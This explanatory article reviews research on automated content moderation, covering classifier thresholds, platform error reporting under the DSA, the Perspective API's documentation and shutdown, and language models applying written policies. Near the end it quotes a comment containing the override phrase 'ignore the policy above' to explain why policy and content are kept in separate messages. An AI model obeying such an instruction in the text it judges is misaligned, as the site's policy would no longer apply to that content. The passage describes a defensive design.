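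### What happens at Facebook's cutoffs

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared comments just above and just below the thresholds at which Facebook hides or deletes possible incitement to violence. Crossing a threshold makes the action more likely but not certain, because users report some comments that score below it and other systems exempt some that score above it. To estimate the action's effect, they therefore divided the change in later behaviour at the threshold by the change in the chance of the action. For example, if crossing the deletion threshold raises the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and reduces the writers' later rule-breaking by an average of 0.06 comments, then a deletion leads to 0.06/0.5, or 0.12, fewer rule-breaking comments on average.

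The estimated effects of deletion are large. When a comment in a thread of up to 20 comments fell just short of deletion, the thread went on to receive 27.7 more comments on average, and Facebook hid or deleted 1.5 of them. Deletion reduced the number of later comments by 13.2 and the number hidden or deleted by 0.95, though the second estimate has a wide margin of error (0.3 to 1.6). First-time offenders who just escaped deletion wrote 13 comments on average in the following week, and 0.23 of them were hidden or deleted. Deletion reduced these figures by 4.6 and 0.12.

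Much of this drop in rule-breaking happens because people comment less. In the short threads, the number of later comments fell by about 47% and the number hidden or deleted by 63%, so the *share* of comments that broke the rules fell by only about 30%. For first-time offenders, that share fell by about a quarter in the first week. Over four weeks, as these users went back to commenting as often as before, Facebook still hid or deleted fewer of their comments, which is better evidence that they had learned to follow the rules.

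Hiding had no detectable effect, so a platform that cared only about later rule-breaking might lower its deletion threshold a little and delete some of the comments it now hides. But the study measured only later comments and enforcement, not how many comments near the threshold deserved deletion. If Facebook wrongly deleted someone's comment and they stopped commenting, that counts as a success in the results. Hiding might also have an effect if Facebook applied it to worse comments. And deletion may have a larger effect than the study found, because the study compared deleted comments with comments most of which were hidden.

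### A day on Twitter

The error rates in the million-comment example were invented, and measured error rates can be worse. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled tweets from all those posted on 21 September 2022, covering eight languages and four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three trained annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets using a written definition of hate speech. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

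The researchers then tested public classifiers, including Perspective's identity attack attribute, and two small language models. They report average precision, which averages a model's precision over all levels of recall and so doesn't depend on a single threshold. Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck's artificial test cases and 40% on academic datasets, but only 9.4% on the random tweets. Even with the best model for each language or country, no threshold gave both precision and recall above 50%.

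Part of the problem is that the classifiers were judged on detecting hate speech, which is narrower than toxicity. Among the 50 highest-scored tweets in each sample, about a third were offensive but not hateful. Many of those would count as toxic under Jigsaw's broader definition, so a toxicity classifier would do better if judged on toxicity. The exact figures are also uncertain because each sample of 20,000 tweets contained only 31 to 430 hateful ones. The models date from August 2024 or earlier, and platforms have private models and user information that outsiders can't test.

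Tonneau and colleagues conclude that public models make too many errors to remove tweets automatically, and calculate how much human review would be needed instead. If moderators reviewed the highest-scored 10% of tweets, they would see between 70% and 90% of the hate speech in most languages and countries, but only 40% in Turkish. For English, they would have to review 5.1 million tweets a day, which would take 6,000 moderators working at the Times's pace. Based on average figures, only about one in 18 of the tweets they read would be hateful.

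Reviewing the top-scoring 1% of tweets would catch 20–40% of the hate speech, and roughly one in five of the reviewed tweets would be hateful. Most hate speech would stay up, but moderators would find 20 to 40 times as much as they would by reading the same number of tweets at random. The scores are far too unreliable for automatic removal, but they are quite good for choosing which tweets to review first.

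### Meta asks for more confidence

In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of pieces of content a day, and it estimated that one or two in ten of these removals might be mistakes. The next month, it announced that it would accept more misses in order to make fewer mistaken removals. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. For less serious violations, it began to rely more on reports from users. For teenagers, though, Meta kept hiding bullying without waiting for a report, which makes sense under the cost rule if a miss does more harm to a 14-year-old than to an adult.

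Meta reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

These figures are counts of mistakes, which a platform can reduce most easily by removing less. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta took down 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier. If the removals had been as accurate as before, the number of wrongly removed posts in this category would still have fallen by 54%. Some of the posts Meta stopped removing also no longer broke its rules, because it had rewritten its hate speech policy, as Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted.

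Precision is a fairer measure, since it doesn't improve just because a platform removes less. The December 2024 estimate implies a precision of 80–90%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put them at about 91% and 92%. So precision has probably improved, but much less than a 75% cut in mistakes suggests. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that these estimates come from samples of removed content that Meta's own reviewers relabel, and that they cover most but not all enforcement.

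Meta also points out that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. This is weak evidence that its removals were accurate, because Meta removed less than 1% of all content, so the figure would have stayed below 1% even if every removal had been a mistake. People posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, so even an error rate of 0.01% would mean tens of millions of wrongful removals.

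Meta tracks misses through prevalence, an estimate of how often people view content that breaks its rules. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose only slightly at first, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content rose much more:

| Period | Violent and graphic content, share of views on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | (before the new policy) |
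| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mainly changes in how reviewers label the samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The share has roughly tripled, but the new policy isn't the only cause, since Meta also changed its measurements and the news changed during that time. Meta did attribute the increase in the second quarter of 2025 to the changes it had made to reduce mistakes, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the drop at the end of 2025 to adjusted detection, which suggests that the settings affect how much violent content people see.

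These reports don't show whether the new thresholds are better than the old ones. That would take an estimate of how many extra harmful posts people saw for each wrongful removal Meta avoided, and a judgement about whether the trade was worth it.

### What European law makes platforms publish

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) leaves thresholds to the platforms, but Article 15 requires them to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Very large platforms (at least 45 million users in the EU) must also break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. The templates in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) include accuracy, precision and recall, along with the method used to calculate them. The first reports in this format cover the second half of 2025 and were due in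 late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from eight platforms. At first sight, most look excellent. But the three measures together also reveal what kind of material a platform tested its system on. If it calculated accuracy A, precision P and recall R on the same items, the share of those items that broke the rules must have been

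(1 − A) / (1 + R/P − 2R)

The last column of the table applies this formula to the platforms' figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of rule-breaking items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | At most about 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | At most about 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 74% |
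| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible (145%) |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | About 1% |

TikTok's recall of 0.94 and Facebook's 0.52 may not be comparable. TikTok's figures fit a test set in which nearly everything broke the rules, perhaps because it only included content that some system had already flagged. Recall on such a test leaves out violations that nobody noticed. Facebook's figures fit a test set much closer to an ordinary feed, so its lower recall may be more accurate. Snapchat's three figures can't all come from the same items and may be averages over several systems.

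YouTube reported that its automated moderation of user content found 0.15% of violations and had an accuracy of 98.9%. A system that flagged nothing would have had about the same accuracy. For ads, YouTube reported finding 99.96% of violations, but Trujillo and colleagues question whether the two figures are comparable.

The language breakdown is also patchy. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. A figure for Belgium can't show whether a classifier treats Dutch speakers worse than French speakers, which is the kind of fault Nogara and colleagues found in Perspective's German scores.

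It isn't clear which decisions the platforms count as automated. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports, but they didn't mark a single decision as fully automated in the public database where the DSA requires platforms to record each one. X marked almost all its recorded decisions as made without automation, although it made most of them on the day the content appeared.

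*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) points out that the DSA never defines "accuracy", so a platform may calculate it as the share of removals that users didn't successfully appeal. The platform could then raise its reported accuracy by granting fewer appeals. The law also doesn't require platforms to state in advance what error rate they would accept, so no published figure can count as a failure.

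The three researchers at Meta propose a check that would work if platforms did commit to a maximum error rate. When a platform reverses a removal on appeal, it admits that the removal was wrong, so the number of successful appeals is a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. Suppose a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be mistakes, removes a million posts, and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. At least 4.7% were then mistakes, and the platform has broken its promise. It could dispute this only by showing that more than 36% of the reversals were not admissions of error, for example because it restored the posts as a goodwill gesture. The check works even if few users appeal, or if those who do are unusual, because wrongful removals that nobody appealed could only make the true number higher.

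User reports allow a similar check on misses. If the same platform also removes 140,000 posts that its systems missed but users reported, its recall is at most 1,000,000/1,140,000, or about 88%.

Agarwal and colleagues haven't tried either check on real data. Passing them would also prove little, since a platform that makes appeals difficult will receive few. But with a promised error rate, users would at least know how many wrongful removals the platform is willing to accept, which they currently have to guess from what disappears.

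## How do open release and documentation shape use?

European law requires large platforms to publish some figures about their automated moderation. Jigsaw had no such duty for Perspective, but it released datasets, example code and research papers. It also let outsiders query the models for free, though it never released the models themselves. People call all of this "open", but each kind of access lets others do something different with a classifier.

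### What a builder can release

A free interface lets outsiders submit text and read the scores, which is enough to find errors. They also need the training data and the annotators' instructions to explain those errors. Training code lets them repeat or change the training. If they have the weights, the numbers a model learns during training, they can run the classifier on their own computers even after its builder stops supporting it. A version history lets them check whether two scores from different years came from the same model.

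| | Perspective | Detoxify | OpenAI's moderation endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | In part | Yes (Jigsaw's public data) | No |
| Annotation instructions | In part | Jigsaw's rating scale | No, only a fixed list of 13 categories |
| Code | Example code and moderation tools | Full training code | No |
| Weights | No | Yes | No |
| Interface | Free on application, until 31 December 2026 | Free software to run oneself, or a hosted service | Free |
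| Version history | Announcements of some updates | Dated change log | None: one name for a model that may change |

Jigsaw could not publish all of Perspective's training data. Conversation AI explains that some contributors did not want the comments they shared to become more widely available. That is reasonable for a newspaper sharing its archive, but it means nobody outside Jigsaw can rebuild Perspective or trace an unexpected score to the training comments that influenced it.

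Detoxify, Unitary's open classifier, comes much closer to full release, but its users can still lose track of which version they are running. Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, the download page for one of its models, warns that the copies there give different results from the Detoxify software. In September 2021, Unitary also replaced the weights behind the model name "unbiased" with new ones trained on more data. A researcher who reports only that they used Detoxify's unbiased model could mean any of these versions. Detoxify's change log at least dates the switch. OpenAI's endpoint, as Hartmann and colleagues describe it, has a single name ending in "latest", and OpenAI can change the model behind that name.

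### From Jigsaw's contests to forum software

Jigsaw ran three public contests on Kaggle. In 2018 it asked for a model that could recognise threats, obscenity, insults and identity-based hate in Wikipedia comments. The 2019 contest used Civil Comments and rewarded models with less bias around mentions of identity, and the 2020 contest asked for models that work in several languages. According to Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, the later two addressed known limitations of Perspective, so Jigsaw was partly seeking outside help to improve its own tool.

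Unitary trained one Detoxify model for each contest and called them "original", "unbiased" and "multilingual". The contest leaders had combined several models to raise their scores slightly, whereas Unitary wanted models that were easy to use. Detoxify's AUC on the 2018 data was only slightly lower than the winner's, at 0.986 compared with 0.989.

Anyone who downloads Detoxify also gets Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, because the labels follow Jigsaw's rating scale. The multilingual model applies that definition to other languages. Unitary trained it partly on the 2018 Wikipedia comments translated into French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Turkish and Russian. The translations presumably kept the labels annotators had given the English text, so if a mild English insult becomes a severe one in Turkish, the model still learns that it is mild.

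The label "unbiased" also overstates what the model can do. For identity, Unitary trained and tested it on only the nine groups with more than 500 examples in the contest's test set. These include Muslims, Black people, and gay men and lesbians, but not Asian or transgender people.

Discourse then built all three models into its forum software and recommended "unbiased" over "original" because the newer model was meant to avoid carrying over biases from the training material. This was sensible advice, but a forum owner who followed it would not learn which groups the bias test had left out. Because the weights were open, forums that hosted their own software could run the classifier themselves instead of sending members' posts to Google.

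Discourse's staff later reported that the models worked well for companies that tolerate no toxicity on their forums, but flagged far too much in more relaxed communities. They planned to replace the feature with language models that follow each forum's own instructions. They also considered two ready-made moderation models, which had performed "very well" in internal tests on the dataset from Jigsaw's original contest. Because those tests measure how well a model reproduces Jigsaw's standard, they can't show that it suits the communities that found that standard too strict.

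### Model cards and records of annotation

A model card is a one- or two-page document that describes what a model is for and how well it works. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format after researchers had repeatedly discovered biases only once a system was in use. A card has nine parts: basic details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Results should appear separately for each relevant group and for combinations such as older women, because a good average can hide a bad result for one group.

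"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a card for Perspective's toxicity model as one of its two examples. The card compares the model's first and fifth versions and shows much the same improvement on words such as "gay" as Borkan and colleagues found. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a card at launch might have revealed the first version's problem with these words earlier.

The card would be little help to a newsroom choosing a threshold, though. Its results come only from artificial sentences, which it describes as covering "a small set of very specific comments". Its only metric is pinned AUC, which measures how well the model separates toxic from harmless sentences about one group when they are mixed with sentences about others. The team behind Perspective later published a paper on the limitations of this metric. The card gives no error rates at any threshold, although the paper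 that presents the card recommends stating thresholds and suggests a slider to show how performance changes with them. An editor could learn from the card that the fifth version treats identity terms more evenly, but not how many acceptable comments a threshold of 0.8 would stop.

Mitchell and colleagues concede that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and recommend outside audits as well.

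Model cards describe the finished model and usually say little about the labels. CrowdWorkSheets, a framework for people who build datasets, covers that earlier stage. Jigsaw's *Research* lists the decisions it asks them to record:

- how they formulated the task
- how they selected annotators
- which platform and infrastructure they chose
- how they analysed and evaluated the data
- how they will release and maintain the dataset

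A completed documentation sheet for Perspective could have shown which labels came from which version of the instructions. Hartmann and colleagues point out that without one, outsiders can show that Perspective over-flags a dialect but can't establish whether the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments caused it.

### Did anyone follow the warnings?

According to Perspective's model card, Jigsaw did not intend the model for fully automated moderation or for judgements about specific individuals. The second restriction is fairly easy to explain, because the model scores one piece of text and, for privacy reasons, does not use the writer's earlier posts. A high score for one furious comment is therefore weak evidence about the person who wrote it.

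Some clients respected these limits. Perspective API's *Case Studies* describes how The New York Times used the scores to help human moderators sort comments. The newspaper also ran its own test for bias and told its moderators the results, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google*. Discourse's Perspective plugin warns writers and sends flagged posts to moderators, as Jigsaw recommended.

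The gaming platform FACEIT ignored both warnings by issuing automatic bans, and Jigsaw's praise for the results probably discouraged other clients from taking the model card seriously. These are single cases, several from Jigsaw's own publicity, so we can't infer from them which behaviour was more common.

Jigsaw could have enforced its advice because clients had to apply for access, though Hartmann and colleagues note that its criteria for accepting them remained opaque. Unitary has no such control over Detoxify. It recommends the software for research, for further training on carefully built datasets, and for helping moderators flag harmful content faster, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can use them however they like. Releasing weights lets people keep using a model whatever its builder decides, even when the builder is trying to prevent misuse.

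### Choosing a model that somebody else built

Documentation matters most to people who choose a finished classifier by its name. In *Using Off-the-Shelf Harmful Content Detection Models*, Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined whether these users can trust that name. They studied three popular models: Perspective for toxicity, one by Davidson and colleagues for offensiveness, and one by Aluru and colleagues for hate.

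The researchers used a dataset that imitates the models' training data rather than testing the models directly. It contains 3,481 comments on political news from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Five crowd workers had judged whether each comment was hateful, offensive or toxic, using definitions taken from the models' builders or close to theirs. The researchers coded 909 comments by hand for features such as sarcasm, threats, insults and the comment's target. They ran regressions on the 823 that had a target to see which features predicted the majority label.

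The workers barely distinguished between the three labels. Of the comments that a majority labeled toxic, about three-quarters were also labeled offensive by a majority. Insults and name-calling predicted all three labels, although name-calling appears in none of the definitions. Threats and sarcasm predicted the toxic label, though neither appears in Jigsaw's definition.

The researchers also report that comments aimed at groups were more likely to get the hateful label, as its definition would suggest. This finding is weak because the category covered individuals as well as groups, the result was significant only at the 10% level, and the same feature predicted the toxic label more strongly.

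Which workers labelled a comment had the largest effect on whether a majority called it toxic. The paper presents its results as odds ratios from logistic regression, but several of its log-likelihoods are positive, which is impossible for that method with yes-or-no labels but would be consistent with ordinary linear regression. If the paper used linear regression, a threat raised the chance of a toxic majority by about 34 percentage points and name-calling raised it by 31 points. That chance was also about 20 points higher when a comment went to five workers who usually called 10 percentage points more comments toxic than another five did.

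Agreement was poor for every label, with Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5. Social scientists usually want 0.8 and consider 0.667 the minimum for tentative conclusions. Because these results come from imitated training data, they are evidence of how people apply vague definitions but only indirect evidence of what Perspective detects.

Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues turned their findings into a decision tree with eight questions:

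1. Does the model's definition name features that an annotator can see in a comment? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 4.
2. Does the definition match what you want to detect? If so, go to question 6.
3. Does it match in part? If not, choose another model.
4. Can you adapt the model to your needs? If so, go to question 6.
5. Are you mainly looking for insults or name-calling? If not, choose another model.
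6. Did the annotators receive the definition? If not, choose another model.
7. Does the definition contain terms that people could read in very different ways? If not, the model is a good candidate.
8. Did the annotators get guidance on those terms, or is there evidence of how they understood them? If not, choose another model.

Suppose a newsroom wants to use Perspective to catch insults. Jigsaw's definition describes a comment's effect on readers rather than its visible features, so the newsroom skips to question 4 of the decision tree. It can't alter Perspective, but it is looking for insults, and the annotators received a definition. That definition includes "likely to make someone leave a discussion", which people can interpret in many ways, and Jigsaw published no guidance on how to judge it. Following the tree would probably lead the newsroom to choose another tool, even though Perspective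 did fairly well on openly abusive news comments in the 2024 audit of five commercial services.

The tree is a good checklist for reading documentation, but it has no step for trying the model on one's own comments. A newsroom will often learn more from labeling a few hundred of its comments than from reading any definition. The researchers have not yet tested the tree with people choosing a model.

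### Updates without notice

Documentation also goes out of date. Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly and ran a mailing list for announcements, but said it could not notify users of every update and that scores might change without warning. Users had no way to request an older version.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured how changes in Perspective's scores affected research on language models. It used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from web pages. Researchers give the first part of a sentence to a language model and score the model's continuation with Perspective. The collection came with scores from 2020 or earlier. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same opening phrases in February 2023, the number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports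 a 49% reduction, although its counts give 46%.

They then rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that ranks models on toxicity and other measures. Thirteen models got a different result on the main toxicity measure, and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place because its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The ranks exaggerate the change, since many models had almost the same score and small shifts reordered them. The least toxic models hardly moved. Still, these changes appeared when HELM had been running for only about six months, and people use such rankings to choose a model.

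Unannounced updates can also make a new method look better than it is. UDDIA, a technique for making language models less toxic, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts a few months later, the figure was 23.6%. Anyone who scored a new technique in 2023 and compared it with the published 33.2% would have overstated its improvement by almost ten percentage points because Perspective had changed.

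Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the texts they scored and the date they scored them. They also recommend that benchmark maintainers rescore a fixed set of texts whenever they add a model, and rescore everything if the scores for that set have changed. Similarly, a site that scores the same 500 comments every month will notice when its threshold of 0.8 no longer flags the comments it used to.

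Freezing a classifier also has a drawback, because some of the changes clearly corrected errors. The earlier version gave a score of 0.87 to a phrase introducing Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, and the later version gave it 0.01. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. A phrase with an obscenity that the earlier version had missed rose from 0.11 to 0.89. Pozzobon and colleagues picked out the largest changes, so these examples don't show that most changes were improvements. Jigsaw could have served both researchers, who need a version that stays the same, and websites, which need one that improves, by keeping each old version available for a while under its own name.

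### Scrutiny and its limits

Many of Perspective's errors came to light because people could try it. In slides for a 2019 talk at Data Council, Jigsaw said its public demo had helped it "find and fix problems". *Critical Perspectives* (Rosenblatt, 2022) describes a benchmark, built by outside researchers, that exposed further shortcomings in how Perspective handles several kinds of toxic language. Companies that don't let outsiders test their classifiers avoid this kind of public criticism.

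The 2024 audit found serious errors in the closed services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI by sending them text. But an auditor who has only the scores must guess at their causes, as Nogara and colleagues found when they tried to explain Perspective's high scores for German. Outsiders can't even query most of the systems that large platforms build for themselves.

Published models can also be studied by people who want to avoid detection.

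### One tool to filter and to grade

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed how researchers had used Perspective. They searched three databases, obtained the full text of 397 papers and classified them mainly from the passages that mention Perspective. They then excluded papers that had not used it and added 12 found through citations, for a total of 241 papers.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
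| A system to compare with other classifiers | 83 |
| Grading the output of language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering text for training language models | 29 |
| Criticism of Perspective itself | 18 |

So 140 papers used Perspective's scores as a measuring instrument. The true number is probably higher, since a Google Scholar search by Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues in July 2024 found more than 750 publications that used or discussed Perspective. The split between categories is approximate because one researcher sorted the papers, and a language model checking the work assigned the same category only 80% of the time.

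Hartmann and colleagues worry most about using the same classifier to filter a language model's training data and to grade its output. Suppose a company collects web pages to train a language model and deletes every page that Perspective scores above 0.5. The deleted pages include a forum where drag queens tease each other, because Perspective misclassifies the teasing as abuse. The language model therefore learns less about how the forum's members talk. The company then tests the finished model by scoring its output with Perspective. The model passes easily, partly because it never learned to write in ways that Perspective scores as toxic. The result doesn't show that the filter removed harmless speech, because the test makes the same error.

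Researchers used Perspective's scores to label training examples for new classifiers and for methods that make language models less toxic, then used Perspective again to judge the results. A new system that copied Perspective's errors would do better on such a test than one that corrected them.

Hartmann and colleagues report that Google and DeepMind filtered training text with Perspective, and cite research by Xu and colleagues showing that such filters disproportionately remove text by minority groups. They acknowledge that they haven't measured how large the effect is. It surely varies, because a developer who also has people read the model's output could notice the missing text. The problem also matters for moderation, because sites are now handing moderation to language models that may have learned from filtered text.

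### After the shutdown

Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because demand for a standalone tool has fallen and it would rather take up new challenges. It offers no direct help with migration. Discourse is steering its customers towards language models, and other clients must find their own replacement. If Jigsaw had published the weights, clients could have kept using the model they knew, with its faults, for as long as it was useful. Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release the models for each language and the annotation guidelines even now.

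They also set out ten requirements for a successor:

| Requirement | What the successor should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give every release a version number and record the model, data and metric behind each result |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where that stops applying |
| Context | Consider who is speaking, who the target is and what came before |
| Uncertainty | Return a score that reflects how far people agree |
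| Languages | Test and report each language separately |
| Independence | Stay open source, free of any one company and separate from the systems it grades |
| Transparency | Open the weights, data and annotation instructions to auditors |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the communities affected, and record their disagreements |
| Accountability | Submit to continuous outside audits and publish what changed in response |
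| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that no single funder can end the service by leaving |

Hartmann and colleagues judge that no available classifier meets both of the first two requirements. Some of the ten requirements also conflict with each other. A classifier needs data on speakers and targets to judge context, and transparency about annotators means publishing facts about them, so both put people's privacy at risk. The researchers recognise this conflict but don't resolve it, and they don't estimate what the project would cost. As a precedent, they cite Dynabench, a platform for testing language models that began inside Meta and moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing.

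The list mainly reflects what researchers need, as its compilers admit. A small newsroom might care more about quick corrections and a tool that its only developer can install in an afternoon.

To preserve a partial record of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues used it to score 77 public datasets between May and August 2026 and released the scores for 5.9 million texts. Perspective doesn't report which model version produced a score, so they recorded the time of each query instead. They published identifiers rather than the texts, so users must fetch the texts from the original datasets, and some may have disappeared.

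The archive can't recover the scores that earlier versions would have given, which leaves many older findings impossible to check. It is more useful for comparing a replacement with Perspective. If Perspective scored 3% of the comments in a dataset above 0.8, a site could find the threshold at which its new classifier also flags 3%, then read the comments on which the two disagree. The site's own comments would make a better sample than any public dataset, but the site has to score them with Perspective by 31 December.

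## Can a language model with a written policy replace a trained classifier?

A site that has to replace Perspective by the end of 2026 can install another trained classifier, or it can write down its rules for a language model to apply. A trained classifier learns its rule from thousands of labelled comments, so changing the rule means changing the labels and training again. A language model can already follow written instructions, so the site puts its rules in a policy prompt, which the model processes again for every comment. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-as-Prompt* that this removes the need for a large labelled training set.

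### One comment under two policies

Suppose a newspaper's policy has two clauses:

1. Remove insults aimed at a particular participant in the discussion.
2. Allow harsh criticism of opinions.

Suppose someone posts the comment about the climate that ends "If you think differently you're an idiot". A set-up like the one in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) takes four steps to decide how to moderate it. The numbers in this example are invented.

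1. The newspaper's software joins three pieces of text: an instruction ("Does this comment break the policy? Answer yes or no"), the policy and the comment.
2. The model processes all of this and gives each possible next word a number for how well it fits. Suppose "yes" gets 0.3 and "no" gets 2.0.
3. The software converts the two numbers into a probability that the comment breaks the policy: e^0.3 / (e^0.3 + e^2.0) = 0.15.
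4. The newspaper's threshold is 0.5, so it publishes the comment.

The editors then add a third clause: "An insult aimed at everyone who holds an opinion counts as an insult to each participant who holds it." With the longer policy, the model gives "yes" a score of 2.0 and "no" a score of 0.3 for the same comment. The probability of "yes" is now 0.85, and the comment goes to a moderator.

The editors only had to write one sentence, with no training. With a trained classifier, they would have had to find the training comments that insult people for their opinions, pay annotators to relabel them, and retrain the model. Palla and colleagues note that relabelling old data is often impractical.

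A written policy can also leave out some risks. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a model that judges content against whatever policy is active, acknowledges that the model may label a risk "safe" if no active rule covers it. The threat "I know where you park your car" contains no insult, so a model that applied the newspaper's three clauses faithfully would allow it. The editors also need a clause about threats.

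### Guard models and models that apply any policy

Guard models are language models fine-tuned to separate safe from unsafe content, mainly in chatbot prompts and responses. Meta's Llama Guard has a list of hazard categories in its prompt. According to *NExT-Guard* (2026), it returns "safe" or "unsafe", often with the category that applies, while Google's ShieldGemma covers risks such as sexual content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose harm depends on the context or on whom you ask. A site can treat "controversial" content as safe or unsafe depending on how strict it wants to be, much like choosing between two thresholds.

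These categories suit chatbots better than comment sections. "It was 1994, you absolute muppet" is rude but hardly hazardous, so a guard model may accept it even if a newspaper wants to keep rudeness out. The categories aren't completely fixed, though. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tests safety models on a written policy for the social network Bluesky by replacing their categories with Bluesky's.

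Other developers aim to build models that can apply any policy, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which has versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. *SafePyramid* (2026) describes a set-up in which the developer message contains the policy and the required answer format, and a separate user message contains the content to be judged. This separation is sensible because a comment can contain its own instructions, such as "ignore the policy above".

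*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller model of the same name from the company Zentropi. The model has 9 billion parameters and runs on a single consumer graphics card. Its builders trained it on contradictory examples, in which the right label for a text depends on the policy that comes with it, so the model has to use the policy and can't rely on memorising which texts are bad. The paper reports that CoPE matched or beat the leading models of the time in seven areas of harm, at 1% of their size. That is encouraging for small sites, although the comparison comes from the model's builders and is a year old.

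A small model may lose its compute advantage if it has to run several times per post. Shieldstral-1.0-3B, a recent release in the Bluesky test, handles one question about a post and a policy per run. Bluesky's policy has ten harm labels, so the researchers ran the model ten times for each post. A larger model that covers all ten labels in one run might use about as much compute.

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, that accept a written policy but return a choice or a probability instead of generating text. One of the five benchmarks pairs Reddit comments from the same discussion, where one comment broke a named rule of that community and the other didn't. Jev matched or beat specialised systems in several of the tests, and it generally improved when the prompt included the five most similar past decisions. Adding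 past decisions to Laya's prompt often changed how many comments it flagged without making it better at telling violations from acceptable comments. Jev's confidence was useful for picking out decisions that a person should review, but it wasn't consistently calibrated, so a site would still need to check how often Jev is right about its own comments when the confidence is 0.8.

### Sending only the hard cases to a language model

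Most comments are harmless, and running a language model on all of them is wasteful. The delivery company DoorDash used to moderate its chats with language models alone, which was costly. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes the hybrid that replaced this system. Fast classifiers handle the obvious cases, and a language model scores the rest on several scales. DoorDash's staff can also test a new workflow on past messages before using it. Pereira reports that the hybrid reduced safety incidents and delays while handling millions of messages a day.

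In the million-comment example, 20,000 comments were toxic, and the classifier at the low threshold flagged 16,000 of them along with 49,000 acceptable ones. Suppose the site sends these 65,000 comments to a language model instead of removing them, and the model flags 90% of the toxic ones and 10% of the acceptable ones. The site then removes 14,400 toxic and 4,900 acceptable comments. Precision rises from 25% to 75%, recall falls from 80% to 72%, and the language model processes only 6.5% of all comments.

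However good the language model is, it can't catch the 4,000 toxic comments that the classifier let through. Those are likely to include a lot of politely worded contempt, which small classifiers often miss, as Perspective did in the 2024 audit, but which language models might be able to recognise. A hybrid is therefore better at clearing harmless comments that contain "gay" or a friendly swear word than at finding polite contempt. The site could estimate how many toxic comments it misses by having moderators read a random 1% of the comments that the classifier cleared. In this example, that would be 9,350 comments, about 40 of them toxic.

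A builder can also use the language model to label a training set under the written policy, then train a small classifier on those labels. The classifier is fast and inexpensive to run, but the rule is again fixed in the labels, and the classifier learns the language model's mistakes along with the policy.

### When two wordings of the same policy disagree

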